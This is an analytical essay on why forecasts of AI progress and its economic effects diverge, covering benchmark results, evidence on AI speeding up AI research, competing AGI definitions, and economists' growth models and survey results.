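Since 2025, AI models have improved in several areas where sceptics saw limits. Sceptics said, for example, that models could not reason about unfamiliar situations. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its game-like environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to an ARC Prize result that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Its score on the standard setup was 70.3%. Models have also improved at very hard mathematics, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, and at sustained work on a single task, with time horizons growing from about an hour in early 2025 to 27 hours. They have improved less at work that involves judgement, as their failures in Hong's office tests and at designing evaluations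 for METR show.

A sceptic can respond to this record by saying that the benchmarks never captured the ability in question, so a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 proves only that models can solve ARC-AGI-3. This may be correct, but a sceptic who says it every time models pass a supposed limit is no longer making a forecast. It is better to name the remaining limit in advance, in a form that a test could refute. A forecaster who assumes that models will pass every limit because they passed several is also extending a trend, from even fewer data points than METR has. The limits that models passed fastest were mostly on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best.

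Toner's question about tools is partly about capability and partly about choice. Agents that work alone for hours are already less like tools than chatbots that wait for each question. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control of advanced AI is a claim about what companies and governments will do, as well as what machines will be able to do. Measurements of today's models can't show how much independence owners will give their models in 2030.

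### AI that speeds up AI research

The most ambitious forecasts rely on a feedback loop called *recursive self-improvement*. In this loop, researchers use AI to build better AI, which then helps them more, until AI does the research by itself and progress becomes much faster than any past trend. The scenario *AI 2027* depends on this loop.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI makes possible a further 12%, which then makes possible another 14.4%. Each round is larger than the one before, so progress accelerates. If the first 10% leads only to a further 6%, followed by 3.6%, the improvements keep shrinking and add up to about 25% in total, so the AI improves itself without an explosion.

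Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides each round of the feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The loop could be strong at one step and weak at another, so good evidence about one step does little to settle how strong the whole loop is.

The usual objection concerns the middle step. AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people to think of them, and faster thinking doesn't make a two-week training run finish sooner. A standard formula from computer science shows how much this can matter. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, then

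overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. To get a tenfold speed-up, AI must speed up at least 90% of the work. But this calculation assumes that researchers don't change how they work. Researchers with plenty of cheap labour and few chips could use the labour to plan better experiments and so need fewer of them.

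The best evidence about the size of the effect comes from a METR study of internal Anthropic data, which most people can't check. The study ran from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this share was uncertain. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

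If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. By the formula above, AI must have sped up at least 44% of the work. That is hard to reconcile with the view that shortages of computing power would cancel out almost all the benefit of AI labour, and Davidson thinks the finding rules out some strong versions of that view. It doesn't rule out a limit at three or five times the old pace, which he always considered more plausible.

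METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR warned that its measure could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look fast. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Even if staff write code 12 times faster, their research may speed up less because they still have to wait for results.

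Readers of this assessment drew different conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away, though he listed ways that could prove wrong. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he moved only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam describes, find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, by contrast, is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. Both could be right if the additional money went on something other than computing power, but anyone who attributes the acceleration to spending will expect progress to slow when budgets grow more slowly.

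Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, offers a different kind of evidence. The model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026, OpenAI published the record of its base models' loss on unseen text, its own code, in the post *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI suggested the measure as a way to follow progress and help to pace it. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

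This result avoids some objections to time horizons, because predicting unseen text involves no choice of which tasks to count and no guess about how long people would take. It also weakens the idea that recent gains came only from training on checkable tasks. But it covers only one company, and better ideas from human researchers, larger budgets and help from AI could all produce the same fall in loss. No one has a reliable way to predict from a given fall in loss whether a model can do a given job. OpenAI itself said that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but this record can't confirm that forecast.

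Other evidence suggests a weaker loop. In a public contest, volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on one of the later records. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the rest did worse. People spend roughly $2,500 worth of their time on each 1% gain, so the models were competitive only on small budgets. Developers have since released stronger models, and volunteers had already heavily optimised the starting version, so few easy gains were likely to remain. But AI research as a whole could also run out of easy gains if each discovery makes the next one harder.

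In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI concluded that people remain central to the process. A believer in the loop would point out that these rates are rising quickly, while a sceptic would point out that the slowest step limits the pace of the whole process.

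### Two colleagues with the same data

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two researchers at Epoch AI, recorded a discussion titled *Is It 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* about why they disagreed on when AGI would arrive. They worked in the same office, knew the same charts and understood each other's arguments, yet their estimates of the time until the most important milestones differed by a factor of two or three, with Barnett's the shorter. That difference hardly matters for something expected next year, but over longer periods it can mean expecting a change in 10 years rather than 30.

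They disagreed partly about Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Computers beat the world chess champion long before any robot could clear a dinner table. They also disagreed about transfer, or how far skill in one kind of task carries over to others.

These questions affect how forecasters interpret a new result. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem that experts had failed to solve for decades. A forecaster who expects skills to transfer will take this as evidence that AI will soon run a marketing department. Someone impressed by Moravec's paradox will reply that mathematics was probably one of the easier things for a machine, so the result is weak evidence about marketing. Both have updated sensibly, and more results like this will widen their disagreement.

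A different kind of evidence could narrow the disagreement. The longer forecast would become hard to defend if AI's performance on messy work followed its performance on checkable work after a steady delay, and the shorter forecast would become hard to defend if the gap kept widening. METR's tests of judgement are an early attempt to measure this, but one round of results can't show how long the delay is.

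### What counts as AGI

Some disagreements about when AGI will arrive disappear once each person defines it. Mollick, who judged that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there, uses a fairly modest definition. Many people who put AGI decades away use a much more demanding one.

| Definition of AGI | Who uses it | What a forecaster has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer | Mollick | Good results on separate tasks |
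| Can do most digital work, most of the time | Mowshowitz | Dependable results across ordinary computer work |
| Can replace most workers, or at least most remote workers | Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* | Competence at whole jobs, including the messy parts |
| Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's 2018 charter | Independence, and probably much physical work |

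Someone who uses Mollick's definition could say that AGI will arrive next year, while someone who uses the one in OpenAI's charter could say that it will take 15 years. They might still agree on exactly what AI will be able to do in each of those years. The quickest way to find out is for both to give dates for the same list of abilities instead of for AGI.

In May 2025, the AI newsletter Second Thoughts described how many readers had taken METR's first study as confirmation that AGI, meaning AI that could replace most workers, would arrive within five years. The study measured performance on software tasks, and forecasting the replacement of workers from it requires a definition and several assumptions that the data don't supply. The newsletter thought the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. METR has since measured a much faster pace, which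 weakens the evidence against those forecasts, but going from software tasks to whole jobs still requires further assumptions.

People who agree to use time horizons can still seem to disagree about forecasts when they only define AGI differently. Suppose one will call a system AGI when its horizon reaches a 40-hour working week, and another when it reaches a 2,000-hour working year. The second threshold is 50 times the first, or 5.6 doublings. Even if their forecasts were identical, their dates for AGI would differ by about 20 months at the November pace and by more than three years at the older one.

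Forecasts also depend on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. If that tenfold ratio held and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a forecaster who required 80% success would date any given threshold about a year later than one who required 50%. An employer who needs 99% would have to wait longer still. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks.

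## How assumed capabilities drive economists' growth forecasts

Economists seldom give a date for AGI, but anyone who forecasts AI's effect on growth has to make assumptions about what AI will be able to do. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. After a decade, the lowest estimate would leave an economy 0.7% larger, and the highest would leave it more than 13 times as large. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between such forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Much of the gap comes from a few numbers that forecasters choose before they begin any economic analysis.

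### Acemoglu's calculation

The lowest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) relies on a standard result called Hulten's theorem. It implies that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by their average cost saving. Making 1% of the economy's work 10% cheaper therefore raises productivity by about 0.1%.

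Cunningham sets out the inputs to the 2024 draft. Acemoglu started with an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that about 20% of tasks in the United States were exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or speed them up. He then used an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that firms could profitably automate 23% of such tasks within ten years:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6% of all tasks

On those tasks he expected AI to cut labour costs by 27% on average. Labour is only part of what a task costs, and his final figure implies that it makes up about 57%, so the calculation ends:

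0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071

TFP therefore rises by at most 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, and many later gains would have to come from tasks where the right decision depends on context. He lowered his estimate to below 0.53% to account for this.

All three inputs reflect AI as it was around 2023. The 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated tasks against that year's language models. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues, whose study covered computer vision (AI that interprets images), so it is not an estimate for language models. The 27% saving comes from early trials of AI at work. The 20% is a claim about capability alone, while the 23% also depends on prices and the 27% on how well people use the tools.

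The table below shows how the result changes with the inputs. The new inputs are illustrative round numbers, each about twice the original.

| Inputs | Tasks exposed | Share of those automated | Labour cost saved | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| More tasks exposed | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.4% |
| More of them automated | 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.5% |
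| Larger saving on each | 20% | 23% | 50% | 1.3% |
| All three changes | 40% | 50% | 50% | 5.7% |

Someone who thinks each of the three inputs should be about twice as high will forecast about eight times as much growth, because the inputs are multiplied together. That forecast is 5.7% over a decade, which is still less than 0.6% a year. Even if AI did every task and labour became free, the formula would give 57% over the decade, or about 4.6% a year, so no assumption about AI's capabilities can raise its result to 18% or 30% a year.

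The formula is reliable only for small changes, and it leaves out some ways AI might raise growth. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the draft, objects that Acemoglu dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence, though faster research could double the rate of productivity growth. Acemoglu claims only that his formula applies as long as AI works by making existing tasks cheaper, so a reader who expects AI to invent new medicines has reason to reject the result without disputing any of the inputs.

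Economists can also disagree about the inputs without forecasting better AI. In 2024 the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the published evidence and got a median of 0.68 points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. Part of the range in economists' forecasts therefore comes from disagreement about what AI could already do and how much it helped.

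### The same theory with every task automated

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) builds on Acemoglu's earlier work and also treats the economy as a collection of tasks that people or machines can do. In its baseline AGI scenario, growth reaches 18% a year.

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. If human tasks have no maximum difficulty, people will always have something left to do. If they do have a maximum, perhaps because the brain's own computing power is finite, machines will eventually do everything. Korinek and Suh based their timing on a 2023 estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Their baseline scenario reaches full automation after 20 years, and their aggressive scenario after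 5.

They assume that tasks are complements, so that a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. As long as some tasks need people, those tasks limit output, however many machines there are:

highest possible output per worker = A ÷ (share of tasks that only people can do)²

In the model, output can't exceed A divided by the square of the share of tasks that only people can do, where A is the general level of productivity. The square follows from how strongly tasks are assumed to depend on one another. If people must do half of the tasks, the limit is 4A, and if they must do a tenth, it is 100A. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, this share shrinks by 1% a year, so the limit and output both rise by about 2% a year, close to the growth that rich countries have had for a century.

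When that share reaches zero, the limit disappears. Machines can then build more machines without waiting for anyone, and growth depends on how much of its output the economy reinvests:

growth = (A − ρ − δ) ÷ η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.18

With A at 0.5, a machine produces half its own value each year. Subtracting 4 percentage points for people's impatience to consume (ρ) and 10 for wear on the machines (δ) leaves 36%. Dividing by η, which is 2 and reflects people's reluctance to save heavily when they expect to be richer later, gives growth of 18% a year. The equation contains no measurement of AI. It also doesn't include the date of AGI, so the five-year scenario settles at the same rate, only sooner. The result is sensitive to A, and would be 8% if A were 0.3.

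Acemoglu can therefore share much of his theory with Korinek and Suh and still disagree enormously with them about growth. In his calculation, AI takes on a further 4.6% of tasks and people remain the bottleneck. In the AGI scenarios, machines can do every task, so people no longer limit growth. Korinek and Suh get growth of both 2% and 18% from one model by changing only their assumption about which tasks machines will be able to do, and by when, which is among the most direct evidence for Cunningham's thesis.

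But their paper also suggests that economic forecasts depend on more than assumed capabilities. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, growth eventually stops even if machines can do every task. Someone who expects full automation could therefore forecast either 18% growth or long-run stagnation without contradiction, depending on how much scarce resources matter. Korinek and Suh also consider a society that reserves some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, though machines could do them. This keeps human labour scarce and wages rising, with no change in what machines can do.

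### What Cunningham's table compares

Cunningham finds that most economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most AI insiders expect between 3 and 30. He points out that many of the economists' papers assume no further progress in AI.

The assumptions he records generally support this. In their 2023 report for Goldman Sachs, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and excluded physical and outdoor work. They forecast about 1.5 extra percentage points a year. A 2025 estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model allows for some improvement, with savings on labour costs rising from about 25% to 40% over the coming decades. But it assumes that firms will profitably automate only 23% of exposed tasks, the same figure Acemoglu took from the study of computer vision, and it forecasts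 0.15 points a year.

The low forecasts are also less independent than they look. Economists at the International Monetary Fund used all three of Acemoglu's inputs for Europe, and limited their forecast to five years because the method doesn't capture longer-run transformation. A study for the European Central Bank also used his framework. Some higher estimates are linked too. The Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 1.5 points, based partly on the Goldman Sachs report, and then calculated the effect on output and inflation. Agreement among such papers is weak evidence that they are right, because one wrong estimate of what AI can do would make several of them wrong.

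The high figures also have problems. The 30% comes from GATE, a model built at Epoch AI, and its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not expect US growth that high in the next ten years. Cunningham lists Korinek and Suh's 18% as extra growth, but it is the total growth rate in their model once human labour is no longer scarce. The extra growth would be 16 percentage points above business as usual, and it would not start now.

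Cunningham warns that the figures mix different measures. Some are for TFP, some for output per worker and some for total output, and they cover the United States, the euro area or the whole world. Briggs and Kodnani's ten years start only once businesses have widely adopted AI. Converting every row to one measure might change some forecasts by half, but most of the gap would remain, because the highest forecast is about 400 times the lowest. For example, economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP in the United States, which they equated to 0.4 to 0.9 points of output per worker.

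The division between economists and AI insiders is also not strict. Korinek is an academic economist, but his forecast with Suh is among the highest in the table. Like the insiders, he assumes that machines may soon be able to do everything.

### Expecting AGI and ordinary growth

Growth forecasts depend on more than assumed capabilities. Some people who expect AGI, or think it already exists, don't expect very fast growth. Tyler Cowen was willing to call OpenAI's o3 model AGI in April 2025, but he guessed that advanced AI would add at most half a percentage point to annual growth. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away and that he expected it to blend into the 2% growth of the past.

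Cunningham argues that the arithmetic makes such a combination hard to defend. Figures from Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* illustrate the basic difficulty. If AI fully automates a share x of the economy, output can rise to at most 1 ÷ (1 − x) times its old level. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so automating all of it would add only about 2% to output. Cognitive work is arguably at least 30%, and automating all of that could raise output by about 42%.

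A 42% gain adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to ordinary growth if it is spread over ten years, and about 1.8 points if it is spread over 20. To add only half a point a year, the most that Cowen guessed, it would have to be spread over about 70 years. Firms would probably adopt a machine that does all office work at negligible cost much sooner than that.

But 42% is a ceiling, reached only if AI does the work almost for free and displaced workers find equally valuable work elsewhere. Karpathy or Cowen could say that neither will happen soon. They could also say that they use "AGI" for systems less capable than the 42% estimate requires, and the 2025 model that Cowen called AGI could not run an office unsupervised. In that case they disagree with the AI insiders about capability, even though both groups use the same term.

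Their best argument is that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up the whole economy, just as they limit how much it can speed up research. If people must still do half of the work at their old pace, productivity can at most double, however good the AI is. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave similar reasons for expecting limited growth even from very capable AI, including the years it takes to build power plants and robotic factories. The past also offers some support, since income per person in the United States kept growing at roughly the 2% a year it had averaged for 150 years while computing power grew by about 40% a year under Moore's law.

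The bottleneck argument is strongest while the share of tasks left to people stays large. Windows on Theory estimates that if AI automated a significant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, productivity could rise tenfold within one to two decades. That would break with the slow, steady automation of the past 80 years. Expecting ordinary growth therefore means expecting the remaining share to shrink slowly, either because the last tasks are hard for AI or because people are slow to hand them over.

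Karpathy could also reply that growth without AI might fall below 2%, since many economists think new ideas are getting harder to find. AI could then make a large contribution just by keeping growth at its historical rate. Cowen can't use this argument, because he gave his guess as an addition to growth.

### Scenarios with stated assumptions

Forecasts are easier to compare when forecasters publish their assumptions as inputs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single model and three scenarios for the United States in 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the work, and Korinek now leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI. The researchers say the scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities.

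| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use it for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Total output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
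| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Peter McCrory, one of the researchers, told Axios that the scenarios are not predetermined (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Readers can enter their own assumptions about AI in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version of the model, and see the economy that would result.

The model also relies on Hulten's theorem to approximate productivity gains, so its results are easy to set beside Acemoglu's:

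TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × (share of tasks AI can affect) × (share of that work people use it for) × (gain per task)

The 0.6 is labour's share of income, and the gain per task is in logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 in the three scenarios). The modest scenario gives 0.7% by 2030, the same total as Acemoglu's over ten years. The extreme scenario gives 14.4%, or 13.4% in the full model.

Changing one input at a time shows how much of that twentyfold difference comes from capability. If we start from the modest scenario and raise only people's use of AI to the extreme level, the overall gain triples, from 0.7% to 2.2%. If we instead raise only the two inputs that mainly describe what AI can do, the share of tasks it can affect and the gain on each, the overall gain rises almost sevenfold, to 4.8%. Capability accounts for more of the difference than adoption does, though this result depends on how far apart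 the researchers chose to set each input.

Because the formula multiplies capability by adoption, opposite views can again produce the same forecast. Suppose one person expects AI to be able to affect half of all tasks but people to use it for only a fifth of that work, while another expects it to be able to affect a fifth of tasks and people to use it for half of that work. If they agree on the gain per task, they get the same productivity figure. In *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (Michigan Public, 2026), Korinek says that AI nobody uses has no economic impact, however amazing it is.

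The scenarios differ in more than capability, because the researchers also varied what AI does to workers. In the modest scenario, AI does half of its tasks without a person, and one new task for people appears for every two that it automates. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90% of its tasks alone and no new ones appear. Automation raises output further by shifting income from workers to the owners of machines and drawing in more investment. The model's simplified equations, which are rough for changes this large, put the output gain in the extreme scenario at about 41% before unemployment reduces it. With the same AI but the modest scenario's assumptions about workers, the gain would be about 26%.

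Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults the model's questions in August 2026. By 2030, 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees. A Nobel-level scientific discovery by AI was expected by then by 39%, while 40% said AI would never make one. The median answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario, with output about 8% higher.

Among the public, disagreement about how much AI helps with a task affects the growth forecast more than disagreement about which tasks it will be able to do. In the formula, the median answers give a TFP gain of about 4.6%. Moving only the share of tasks AI can affect from the lower quartile of answers to the upper quartile changes the gain from 2.1% to 6.2%. Doing the same with the time AI saves on each task changes it from 1.0% to 10.8%. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks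 suited to it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half. Some of those respondents may have been describing the chatbots they already use.

Critics say Acemoglu ignored AI's effect on research. Korinek and colleagues included it and found that AI's contribution to new ideas raises output per worker by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Discoveries take years to accumulate, and physical work such as running experiments still limits the pace. But they left out some ways better research could speed up automation, so their model can't produce the explosive growth that believers in recursive self-improvement expect. They say their estimate of AI's effect through new ideas is probably a lower bound. They also assumed no rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they ended their forecast at 2030.

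All three scenarios start from the same estimate that, in mid-2026, AI can affect 14% of the economy's tasks and people use it for a tenth of that work. AI is therefore involved in about 1.4% of all tasks, compared with the 4.6% that Acemoglu expected after ten years. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. If the 2026 statistics show little effect from AI, that effect may stay small or the extreme scenario may be starting, and the researchers say the data so far are consistent with either.

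## What economists forecast when given the same AI scenario

Published growth forecasts can't show how much of the disagreement comes from AI itself, because each forecaster chose their own assumptions about capability, adoption and the economy. A cleaner method is to give many forecasters the same description of future AI and ask each of them what the economy would then do. Karger and colleagues did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the most direct test so far of Cunningham's claim that the disagreement is about the AI. They concluded that economists disagree mainly about the economics.

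### How the survey worked

The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Most of the economists study growth, technology or AI. About half of the AI experts worked for AI companies and the rest for think tanks and similar organisations. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people about eight hours on average, so the answers are more considered than those in most surveys.

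Respondents first gave a probability for each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. These scenarios cover much more than the software jobs described earlier. In the slow scenario, robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people. In the moderate scenario, driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI researchers do years of work in months or days, robots fix plumbing faster than most people can, and AI agents can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive.

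All three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. The researchers asked for the probability that a panel of experts, looking back from that date, would pick each scenario as the best match for AI's actual capabilities.

Respondents then forecast economic growth, productivity, employment and wealth inequality, once taking everything into account and once for each scenario. For growth, they also gave a low and a high figure for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, with a 10% chance that growth would be below the low figure and a 10% chance that it would be above the high one. The researchers wrote to experts whose answers looked inconsistent and invited them to reconsider, for example when an overall forecast fell outside the range of the same person's three scenario forecasts.

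### Large advances in AI, ordinary growth

The table gives each group's average probabilities and its median forecasts of annual growth in the United States.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
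| Growth 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Economists thought it more likely than not that AI would reach at least the moderate scenario by 2030. Yet they forecast overall growth of 2.5% a year, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years. Even rapid progress raised their forecast by only about a percentage point. That is still a large change by ordinary standards, since the American economy last grew by more than 3.5% a year over a decade between 1992 and 2001, as Karger and colleagues point out. But it leaves growth far below the 18% that Korinek and Suh derived for an economy in which machines can do everything.

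The economists expected firms to adopt AI slowly. In 2024, by one estimate, people used generative AI in about 3% of working hours. If AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected that share to reach 24% in 2030 and 62% in 2050. In that scenario, AI could outperform every paralegal and bookkeeper by 2030, and do so as cheaply and reliably as they work today, but people would still work about three-quarters of their hours without it.

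In their written explanations, economists cited the time needed to build power plants and robotic factories. They noted that electrification, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, falling immigration and limited supplies of energy and chips.

Economists who read the same scenario disagreed considerably about what rapid progress would do. For the late 2040s, the middle half of economists forecast growth of 3.0% to 4.5% in the rapid scenario, while the middle half of AI experts forecast 3.1% to 10%. About a quarter of the economists expected growth of at least 5% a year up to 2030 if progress was rapid. This group's median forecast was that 47% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 58% among the other economists.

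### Where the spread comes from

To measure the disagreement, the researchers imagined drawing a growth figure in three steps. They would first pick a scenario according to its average probability, treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario. Then they would pick a forecaster, and finally a growth figure from the range that this forecaster considered possible in that scenario. Many such draws would give a wide spread of figures, whose variance divides exactly into four parts. Let Y be growth, R whether progress is rapid and I the individual forecaster, with E for an average and V for a variance:

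V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y | R] | I])

The table lists the four terms in the same order, with the economists' results for growth up to 2030.

| Part of the variance | An example of what adds to it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | One economist thinks growth under rapid progress could be anywhere from 1% to 6% | 78.7% |
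| Disagreement about effects | One economist expects 3% growth under rapid progress and another expects 5% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | One economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance, and so doesn't know whether it will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | One economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what will happen, and it would remain if all 69 held identical views. Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 16.1% of the spread, and disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounts for 0.3%. Expressed as standard deviations, these disagreements amount to about 0.6 percentage points of growth and less than 0.1 points, respectively.

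These figures are easy to misread, partly because the authors described them loosely in public. A thread announcing the results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, called the whole 5.2% between scenarios "attributable to disagreement about AI capabilities themselves". According to the paper, 4.9 points of that come from each economist's own uncertainty and only 0.3 points from disagreement.

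More than four-fifths of the other 95% is also people's own uncertainty, though a reader of the thread might assume it is all disagreement about effects. When compared correctly, disagreement about effects is about 50 times as large as disagreement about the scenario, which is even stronger evidence against Cunningham's claim.

### Why disagreement about the scenario counts for so little

The formula can be simplified to show where the 0.3% comes from. Let p be the probability of rapid progress, and let g be the gap between average growth under rapid progress and average growth otherwise. Then:

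all variance between scenarios = p × (1 − p) × g²

disagreement about the scenario = (variance of p across forecasters) × g²

Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, and the results imply a gap of about one percentage point up to 2030. The standard deviation of all the growth figures was 1.49 points, so the variance between scenarios should make up roughly this share of the total:

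0.14 × 0.86 × 1² ÷ 1.49² ≈ 0.054, or about 5%

This matches the published result. The economists' probabilities had a standard deviation of about eight percentage points, which gives 0.08² × 1² ÷ 1.49², or about 0.3%.

Both figures depend on the square of the growth gap. Disagreement about the scenario therefore contributes little, partly because these economists think even rapid progress would change growth very little. If rapid AI adds one point to growth, the growth forecasts of someone who gives it a 20% chance and someone who gives it a 7% chance will differ by only 0.13 points as a result. This finding holds for these respondents but may not hold for people who expect AI to transform the economy.

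The first row of the table below comes from the survey. The other rows are illustrations of what would happen if the gap were larger and everything else stayed the same.

| Extra growth under rapid progress | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement about effects | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point (survey) | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
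| 4 points (illustration) | 43% | 9% | 45% | 3% |
| 10 points (illustration) | 12% | 2.5% | 80% | 5% |

With a gap of ten points, disagreement about the scenario would be about twice as large as disagreement about effects, even though nobody changed their probability of rapid progress. The two would be equal at a gap of about seven points. These rows probably make Cunningham's claim look better supported than it is, because people who expected ten extra points on average would probably also disagree more about the exact number.

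Karger and colleagues' example of the invented forecasters D and E, described earlier, works the same way. D and E expect rapid progress to add about 6 and 3.6 points to growth. Their disagreement about the scenario accounts for 11% of the variance, and their disagreement about effects accounts for 3%. The method can therefore produce the result Cunningham expected, if the forecasters think AI will affect growth enough.

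The spread of probabilities also matters. Half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%. If half of the economists had instead said 10% and the other half 80%, like A and B in the swap test, disagreement about the scenario would have made up about a quarter of all disagreement even with a one-point gap, and about 85% with the four-point gap that A and B expected.

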